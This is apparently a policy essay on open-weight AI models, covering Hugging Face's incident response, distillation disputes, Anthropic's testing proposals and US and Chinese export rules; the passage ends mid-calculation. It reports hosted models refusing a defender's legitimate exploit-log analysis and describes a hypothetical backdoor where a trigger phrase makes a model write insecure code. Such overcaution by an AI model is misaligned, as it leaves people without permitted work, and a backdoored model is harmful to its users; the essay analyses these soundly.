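Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from language models that sort its security alerts. To work out what the intruder had done, its staff wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which was full of real attack commands and working exploit code. The team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the models' safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as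 launching one.

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model that Z.AI had released on 16 June, and ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, decode the attack code, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this took hours instead of the usual days. During the analysis, neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test an open model they can run themselves before they need it. Although its business rests on open models, it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

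The case is good evidence that safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open model was capable enough to do the work instead. It is weak evidence that open release helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker could run GLM 5.2 with equally little supervision. The intruders were closed models whose developer had relaxed their refusals, so the incident also doesn't show what attackers do with open weights.

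Vetted access to a less restricted closed model might have worked too. Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already given selected security firms and researchers access to advanced models for finding software flaws. But Hugging Face would have needed approval in time, whereas it could use GLM 5.2 without anyone's permission.

This did require a lot of hardware. GLM 5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Grid the Grey's *First Look*. Even compressed to four bits each, they need about 380 gigabytes of memory. That takes five processors of a kind that can run the larger gpt-oss model on just one. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a business without such machines could do the same job with a much smaller model, but Hugging Face's experience isn't enough to tell.

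### What a start-up takes on

For a small company, running a model itself usually costs more than paying someone else to run the same model. Suppose a start-up processes 100 million tokens a day. A provider charging $0.13 per million would bill it $13. Renting a single accelerator at an assumed $2 an hour costs $48 a day, whether or not any requests arrive, and a large model needs several. The start-up would have to process about 370 million tokens a day to justify renting even one. Small models are an exception, because many run on a computer the user already owns. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, though a few very large models raised the average to 20.8 billion.

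The start-up must also keep the service running, protect the machines that hold the model, control who can reach them, and check the software that comes with each download. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with code hidden in a dataset, and anyone who loads files from strangers runs a similar risk. A start-up can pay an inference provider to do much of this work, but it then depends on a supplier again.

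When the developer publishes a corrected version of the model, the start-up has to notice it, install it, repeat its own fine-tuning and test the product again.

Some faults may be hard to find. A developer, or someone who repackages its model, could train the model to write insecure code only when a request contains a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase. An investigator could also search the training data, but it is less often available. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Customers of closed models usually cannot inspect the data either, but they have a supplier they can question.

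A start-up that uses an open-weight model may have less recourse against its supplier when something goes wrong. If it puts the model into a medical or financial product, it becomes the deployer, and an injured customer will probably complain to it first. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* notes that Z.AI released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence. That standard licence offers the material "as is" and disclaims the authors' liability. A start-up that buys a hosted service can try to negotiate a warranty or a promise of compensation. One that has fine-tuned a free model may also struggle to prove that the fault was there before.

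### What different users want

Most people who download models probably have harmless purposes. Download records don't show motives, but the kinds of model people choose are some indirect evidence. Longpre and colleagues classified the most popular models on Hugging Face up to August 2025 by what they produce. About 51% of downloads were of models that turn text or images into numbers, which software uses for searching and sorting. These models cannot write a phishing email or fake a photograph. Text generators accounted for 22% and image generators for 19%, and most concern about misuse is about these two groups.

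A small number of users, such as criminals, want open models because no outsider monitors what they do. Hospitals that keep patient records in-house and security teams that study attacks benefit from the same privacy. A rule that ended this privacy for criminals would also end it for hospitals and security teams, unless someone could tell these users apart without seeing what they do.

Misuse often harms people who do not use the model. They have no contract with the developer, the host or the user, and they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer model. Users' demand for open models is therefore weak evidence of what these people would accept.

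### Why users rarely pay to protect strangers

Start-ups do pay for some safeguards. A company that sells a homework assistant will filter out obscene answers, because parents would otherwise cancel. It has much less reason to check whether a customer is using its product to harm someone else.

Suppose such checks cost a start-up $50,000 a year and prevent $400,000 of expected harm to outsiders. If lawsuits and bad publicity would have cost the start-up 2% of that harm, the checks save it $8,000. The start-up therefore loses $42,000, even though society as a whole gains $350,000. The checks will also block some honest requests, as Anthropic's models did at Hugging Face, and a competitor without them can offer a cheaper and less irritating product. Some founders will pay for the checks anyway because they think it right, but competition makes it harder to keep doing so.

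Customers are unlikely to make up the difference, even if they could be victims themselves. If the start-up has 1,000 customers, each would have to pay $50 a year for the checks. If the harm would fall at random on a million people, including those customers, the checks would reduce each customer's expected loss by 40 cents.

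## Developers that keep their best models closed: the case for testing before release

If neither start-ups nor their customers have much reason to pay to protect strangers, someone else could test models for dangerous abilities before release. Anthropic is the best-known company to argue for such testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out its position on 27 July 2026, after the company had declined to sign the industry letter. At the time, Anthropic had never published a model's weights (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

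### What Anthropic asks for

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because users pay only for the computing needed to run them. He also opposed the ban on Chinese models that American officials were considering. The ban would restrict legitimate American businesses, and he did not expect attacks to come from them.

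His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Open weights hardly matter to this danger, since a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights probably add to that risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

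Amodei proposes three measures. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling, because China makes too few chips to train stronger models than America's. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a developer build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work.

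Testing before release can prevent more harm when a model is open than when it is closed, even if the two are equally dangerous, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. Suppose that releasing a model brings society 80 units of benefit if it is harmless and does 120 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that one model in five is dangerous. Publishing the weights untested is then worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 120 = 40 on average. A perfect test would stop the dangerous releases and raise the average to 64, a gain of 24. Now suppose the same model is closed, and its developer would withdraw it after a quarter of the harm if it were dangerous. An untested release is then worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 30 = 58, so a perfect test adds only 6. Even a test that caught half of the dangerous models would add 12 for open weights, before subtracting the cost of testing and the losses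 from delays and false alarms.

Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he argues, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

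A defender who uses a model to find a software flaw can send out a fix over the internet. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to millions of people, and a model can speed up only some of that work. The pandemic is good evidence for this part of the argument. The other part, that a model could make an attack quick and easy, is a forecast about models of unspecified ability, and Amodei gives no measurements for it. He wants tests to settle the question, which is reasonable when evidence is missing, but the biology argument therefore supports testing much better than it supports keeping any particular model closed.

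### What a closed developer stands to lose

A good free model limits what a closed developer can charge. A customer who can run an open model for c dollars per task will pay at most

c + (value of the closed model's work − value of the open model's work).

If an open model costs $0.20 per task and a closed one saves $3 more of an employee's time, the closed developer can charge up to $3.20 per task. If a better open model at the same price cuts that extra saving to $0.50, the closed developer can charge only up to $0.70, even though its own model is as good as before.

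One customer, Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects similar pressure from Nvidia's open models.

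The pressure may take time to affect Anthropic's revenue. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks lasts six to twelve months but that switching stays difficult for longer, because customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deep into their software and compliance systems. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that business customers were still paying premium prices in late July.

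All three of Amodei's measures could help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls would slow the Chinese companies behind many of the strongest open models, and a crackdown on distillation would make it harder for rivals to benefit from Anthropic's spending on research. Mandatory tests could help because much of their cost is fixed, so they would take a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. If testing a model cost $5 million, that would be a quarter of annual revenue for a start-up earning $20 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic. By August, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026).

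### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them. The new model learns some of the closed model's ways of reasoning or writing code. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, so the dispute is only about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

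In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other companies. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the developers' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

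The researcher Nathan Lambert examined these figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. The Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the dataset that Lambert and his colleagues used at a similar stage of training Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, although training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. Lambert considers Anthropic's concern fair but doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese progress.

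Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the possible gain from distillation with the computing shortage it would have to offset. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. From what it calls patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a developer's computing go several times further, but not ten times. If it went four times as far, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's computing could get the results of one with two-fifths, but would still be behind Anthropic.

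Distillation also covers only part of the training. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, another model's answers do little more than give it a start. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, notes that DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model this way without any borrowed examples, and that this worked, though less efficiently. The researcher expects that Chinese developers could pay experts at home to write examples, as American companies do, and says that they distil because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, felt most by independent developers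 without a large technology company's data.

The argument became diplomatic in July, when Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model, given the dates. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), dismissed the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and said many American companies distil Chinese models.

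Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling. It could do so lawfully, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models' outputs. Critics say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about unauthorised copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not change how much MiniMax learned from Claude.

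The evidence suggests that distillation helped some Chinese developers progress faster, especially in skills where Claude was well ahead, but it doesn't suggest that their progress would stop without it.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape regulation to keep competitors out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the accusation in November 2025 after Anthropic publicised a cyberattack carried out with AI. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told an American senator (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly made the same accusation. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too costly for makers of generic drugs.

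The accusation grew stronger when the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*. Anthropic's reported lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to AI Directory. This spending covered many subjects, so the totals do not show what either company asked for on open weights. "Restrictions" could mean a ban, which would contradict Amodei's post, or the measures against distillation that he openly supports.

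Amodei acknowledged in July that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said that this had "never been my goal". In a fuller answer on X on 15 August, he called it a "false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. By his account, California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the federal tests Anthropic supports would be stricter for the most advanced models than for others. He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation because the best models need so much computing, and that open weights only shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips.

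Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, and he called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Kahn, who reports the exchange, answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even though large chains probably comply more easily. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less applicable to an industry in which only a few companies can afford to train a leading model.

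Amodei is right that a test limited to leading models could hurt Anthropic. On OpenRouter in 2025, open models usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks. If only the closed model had to wait four weeks for tests, and its rivals kept working at the same pace, its lead would shrink to nine weeks. But rivals that rely on distillation would also lose time, because they cannot copy a model before its release.

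An exemption based on revenue would let a small company publish a very dangerous model without testing it. An exemption based on capability, as Amodei proposed in July, would require that company to pay for the test, so the smaller competitors most likely to threaten Anthropic would lose the exemption. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers a capability threshold the right structure but says that AI companies should not set it alone. A government could also keep the testing requirement and pay for small developers' tests.

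A test with identical rules for every model could work as a ban on the best open ones. Suppose two models have the same dangerous knowledge, and both refuse to share it. The closed model might pass because its developer can monitor and block users, while the open one might fail because anyone can remove its refusals. Masnick makes a similar objection, accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. If the difference in risk is real, the unequal result is justified, but developers of open models would need a way to pass. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as one possibility.

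### Mixed interests at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI sells closed models and also publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models. OpenAI signed the industry letter within days, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* repeated reports that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights.

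These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants to be free to publish its own weights and also wants stricter treatment of Chinese competitors. Forlini suggests another motive, a fear that the government will start deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI already had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Google also signed. It sells closed Gemini models, publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and earns money from other developers' models through its cloud. A strong open model can therefore reduce Google's income from Gemini while increasing its income from the cloud. Anthropic has neither open models nor a cloud business to offset income it loses to open models, which may explain its isolation just as well as its principles do.

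OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on how strict the rules should be. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties for companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. The stricter version would have applied to Anthropic too, so a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have had little reason to prefer it.

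### Which claims depend on trusting Anthropic

Anthropic's commercial motive, like that of the letter's signatories, makes its claims weaker evidence but doesn't make them false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that capable models create a serious biological danger. If Anthropic would issue its warning whether or not the danger existed, the reader's estimate should stay at 30%, not fall. If Anthropic would issue it 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 39%.

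| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot withdraw published weights | Whether a downloaded copy runs offline | Nothing |
| A ban on use by American businesses would not stop attackers | Whom the ban covers, and where else people can get the model | Very little |
| Anthropic has never advocated a ban | Its public statements and the bills it has endorsed | What it asks for in private meetings |
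| Chinese developers distilled Claude on an industrial scale | Traces in their models, some of which have called themselves Claude | Anthropic's account records and how it interpreted them |
| Distillation brings Chinese models to within months of the frontier | Experiments that train a model with and without a teacher's answers | How much data each company collected and used |
| Biological attack may outpace defence | How long vaccines take, and independent tests of models | Results that testers keep secret for security reasons |
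| Protection from competition was never the goal | Whether Anthropic supports rules that cost it money | Amodei's motives |

Anthropic's record on rules that cost it money is mixed. It backed the stricter Massachusetts bill. But when the White House raised a security flaw in Anthropic's models in June, the company disputed how serious it was. The government responded with the export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline. Anthropic may have been right about the flaw, but a company that supports testing in general can still object to a particular result, which is a good reason to have someone else run the tests.

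Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models also seems to go against his own interest. That would normally make it more credible, but he had little to lose because most of the industry had already come out against the ban.

Amodei concedes that people have little reason to take AI companies at their word. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their promises. Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine the account records behind its distillation accusations, so that the public could rely less on its word. The auditor could confirm who sent the requests without publishing customers' data or showing distillers how Anthropic detects them.

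## Governments: reasons to promote open models and reasons to restrict them

Governments can overrule developers and obtain information that companies keep private. They have not settled what to do about open-weight models, and the two most important governments, the US and China, each have policies that seem to conflict. In July 2026 the US administration was considering measures against Chinese open models, a year after it had adopted a policy of promoting American ones. That same month China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more openness in AI, while Chinese officials were asking the country's leading developers about limiting what foreigners could download.

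### Why one government can want both

An open model can spread a country's influence at little cost to its treasury. Foreign programmers who download it learn its tools and build products on it, and some of their employers later buy hosting or support from the country that made it. At home, an open model gives start-ups, hospitals and ministries a model that no foreign supplier can switch off. But a government cannot choose who downloads the file, so a rival's army or a criminal gang can use it too.

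Externalities can distort governments' decisions as well as companies', because governments may give little weight to harm abroad. Suppose that publishing a model gives its developer a benefit of 20 and costs it 10, while everyone else receives 100 in benefits and suffers 150 in harm. The world loses 40 overall. Suppose also that 20 of the outside benefits and 15 of the outside harm fall in the developer's own country, and that its government values the influence it gains from the release at 10. The government counts 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 in favour and 10 + 15 = 25 against, so it supports the release. With other numbers, it would block a release that helped the world overall, for instance because the release would also strengthen a rival's army.

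To keep the benefits of open models without the dangers, officials have to decide which models to promote and which to restrict. US officials have done this mainly by nationality, favouring American open models over Chinese ones, while Chinese officials are doing it by how advanced a model is and how it leaves the country.

### The United States: support for American models, suspicion of Chinese ones

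In its 2024 report, NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models available then or to rule out restricting later ones. It proposed that officials collect evidence about risks, compare it with set thresholds and act if a model crossed one. The models it considered were much weaker than Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open, so its conclusion is weak evidence about today's models.

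The Trump administration moved from tolerating open models to supporting them. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards in business and research. It let developers decide whether to release their models and proposed to give start-ups and academics better access to computing. It also called for the government's own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate Chinese models.

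If a country gains influence when its models become the standard, the United States loses influence whenever a Chinese model becomes the standard instead. Promoting American open models while restricting Chinese ones is therefore consistent as industrial policy. It makes less sense as a policy against misuse, since a criminal can remove the safeguards from an American model too.

The US administration has been slow to act against Chinese developers. In 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign firms to which Americans may not sell without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the administration had still not listed them by June 2026 because it did not want to raise tensions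 with Beijing. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. If officials believed this, they let trade diplomacy outweigh a security finding.

Blacklisting DeepSeek would also have had a limited effect on its existing models. American suppliers would have needed licences, which are hard to get, before selling to the company, and that could have slowed the training of its next model. But the listing would not by itself have forbidden people in the United States from downloading DeepSeek's weights, because they would be receiving technology from the company rather than supplying it. Some cloud companies might still have stopped offering the model to avoid trouble with the government.

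In July 2026 officials were considering procurement rules, security advisories and liability for companies that host Chinese models, as well as the Entity List. Procurement rules would bind government agencies and perhaps their contractors. They could affect more of the market than the government's share of spending suggests, because a software company that sells to both an army base and a supermarket may find it simplest to drop Chinese models entirely. Advisories are not binding, but they can be useful if they describe a specific fault that customers can test for.

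CAISI had already published something close to an advisory in September 2025. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A bank choosing a model for customer service should want to know this, but the same information might help a fraudster decide which model to use.

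A ban has a partial precedent. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from that September, from sending updates to American customers. People could legally keep the copies they had, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates, whereas a language model continues to sort emails and write code as well as before. A similar order against Moonshot would apply to new versions and the companies that host them, but would do little about copies already on American machines.

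None of these ideas had led to a general ban by the autumn. American businesses were still openly paying for Chinese models in late September, when Menlo Ventures finished its survey. The Decoder reported that officials preferred selective bans to a general one.

The US government's most forceful action against any model in 2026 targeted closed American models. The June export controls on Fable and Mythos took effect everywhere because Anthropic ran both models itself. The same order against the open-weight model GLM 5.2 would not have stopped any downloaded copy from running. Governments can therefore act most easily against developers that have kept control of their models, which gives developers that dislike such orders another reason to release their weights.

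The administration announced a voluntary framework in June that would give the government early access to leading models. It has not publicly explained how the framework treats open weights, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details. A voluntary scheme would depend on developers' cooperation, and Chinese developers have little reason to show the American government an unreleased model.

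### China: open release as foreign policy

China's government describes its developers' open models as help for poorer countries. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, these models will bridge a global "intelligence gap" that Western companies widen by keeping their technology closed. Its examples include Kimi K3, which cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5 through the API and ranked third on an independent index of model intelligence. Xinhua also cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year, well above the share that Longpre and colleagues found for models created in the year to August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and probably different sets of models, so comparing them does not measure the growth exactly,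 but Chinese models clearly became much more popular.

Kimi K3's lower price does benefit a university in Jakarta that could not have paid for Claude. Xinhua says less about how China benefits. Each developer who builds on Kimi K3 gives China slightly more influence over which tools and technical standards the rest of the world uses, and American companies lose a customer.

In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi recommended openness first and keeping AI secure and controllable second (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), though outside observers have often treated the speech as a promise that Chinese weights would stay open. China's main regulation on generative AI also emphasizes development and security equally. Webster concluded that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

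China's Ministry of Commerce was already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign downloads of their weights and transfers of important training data, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Foreign customers would have kept access to hosted services. Chinese officials worried, among other things, that Western companies would acquire the country's technology and its most promising start-ups. American officials were considering how to keep Chinese models out of the United States during the same period.

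### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed milder rules than those it had discussed in July. With the Ministry of Science and Technology, it published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). The revision would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It covers models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, but excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

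This exclusion protects Kimi K3 and other models that anyone could already download, but it leaves open what happens when a company publishes a new model. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson listed the open-sourcing of AI technology among the kinds of export that would qualify for automatic licences and other simplified treatment, so that a company could in most cases export as soon as it had filed the paperwork. The spokesperson thus indirectly treated new open releases as exports, even if their licences are automatic.

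Companies have read the rules the same way. The ministry required them to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, before the catalogue was final. A week later MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration needed to open-source several recent and forthcoming models and license them abroad, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek registered too. The first publication of a listed model's weights therefore appears to count as an export, but later copying does not.

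The announcement does not mention weights, and its registration form was clearly designed for ordinary sales, with fields for the recipient, destination and expected price. When a company publishes weights, anyone in any country can download them for free.

ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says the draft distinguishes between using a model and obtaining the technology behind it. The table shows how that distinction and the spokesperson's exceptions would apply to a model advanced enough to be on the restricted list.

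| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's API, website, app or online software | Not an export of the model's technology |
| As a small version that runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installed locally abroad, for example on a customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| Installed on a cloud abroad that the developer owns | Export, with an automatic licence available |
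| Published as open weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Downloaded after the weights are already public | Outside the controls |

As drafted, the controls may have the odd effect of encouraging some companies to publish their models' weights. Z.AI, for example, installs models on customers' premises. To install a new, unpublished model for a bank in Malaysia, it would need an ordinary licence. If it first published the weights under an automatic licence, the technology would be public and the installation would seem to need no licence.

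### Which models the draft would cover

The draft sets some numerical limits. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives as examples more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities ranked among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third, so a successor of the same size would probably qualify. GLM 5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would be far below the size limit.

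The limits on training and size can give different answers for the same model. Engineers estimate the calculations needed for training as about six for each parameter in use, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models, including K3, use only some of their parameters for each token. Take an invented model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens. Its training needs about

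6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

calculations. That is less than a tenth of the limit on training, though the model exceeds the limit on size. How many models the rules catch will depend a great deal on whether a model has to pass one of the limits or all of them.

Other controls in the draft would apply to models of any size. Companies could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls core data, meaning data vital to national security, and they would need a licence to export one trained on the less sensitive category of important data. They could export a capable agent with a licence, but not one built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would also ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI,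 and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with AI. A general-purpose model may be good at both tasks even if it was built for neither. If officials treated such a model as hacking technology, the ban could negate the exemption for open source.

Clear thresholds make the rules more predictable for developers expanding abroad, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The thresholds will also move, because a model in the top ten today will drop out when better ones appear, and the ministry has promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

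### What the registration system gives the Chinese government

For now the system mostly lets officials learn which advanced models companies intend to publish and ask questions first. It also gives them a procedure for refusing. Officials could later stop the release of a particular model by requiring an ordinary licence instead of granting an automatic one, without having to build a new system. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as showing that Beijing can stop the outflow of models, though it is not doing so.

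Enforcement is likely to be light at first, because Chinese developers helped to shape the draft. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adopted many of the companies' suggestions and kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry advanced. An American critic of Anthropic might call this regulatory capture. The companies want to be allowed to publish their models, which also suits their foreign users, but nobody in those discussions represented foreigners whom a released model might harm.

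Yuyuan Tantian says that the United States sorts countries into friends and rivals, while China regulates the act of exporting by objective criteria. It cites the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of chips and some model weights according to their destination. That description is fair but incomplete. The framework, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, restricted closed weights but not published ones, so it treated open release more permissively than China's draft does. China also favours some countries, since the ministry has promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded.

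Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for safety takes far fewer. If the weights are public, a government or university that could never build such a model can still test it. This is valuable to countries that would otherwise have to rely on the developer's safety claims. It does not help them much if testing shows the model is unsafe, because by then everyone else has the weights too.

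The public comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministry had set no date for issuing the final catalogue and does not appear to have issued it by early December. Until it does, companies must keep registering their exports, including those they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

### Europe and the middle powers

Most countries have no developer that can match Anthropic or Moonshot. Their governments worry more about losing access to foreign models than about exports of their own. The June controls on Claude Fable 5 showed them that the US government could cut off access, even for customers with contracts.

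European governments have supported open models partly for this reason, and the EU's AI Act exempts them from some duties. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, is building open models for the EU's languages with a budget of about €37 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. The project may well serve Estonian or Maltese better than an American company would, but it is unlikely to replace Claude for difficult programming. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released the weights, training data and code for Apertus in September 2025 so that others could rebuild it. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total.

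Governments that want a stronger open model usually have to build on someone else's. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Critics object that a country that replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one is just as dependent as before.

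The objection is half right, because published weights change what a supplier can do. Suppose a government department gets 100 units of value a month from a model and would need six months to move to another. If it uses a hosted service and the supplier cuts it off, it loses 600. If it holds the weights, it can keep working, and it loses only the improvements it would have received. Let those be worth 3 units in the first month, 6 in the second and so on. Over six months it loses

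3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18 = 63,

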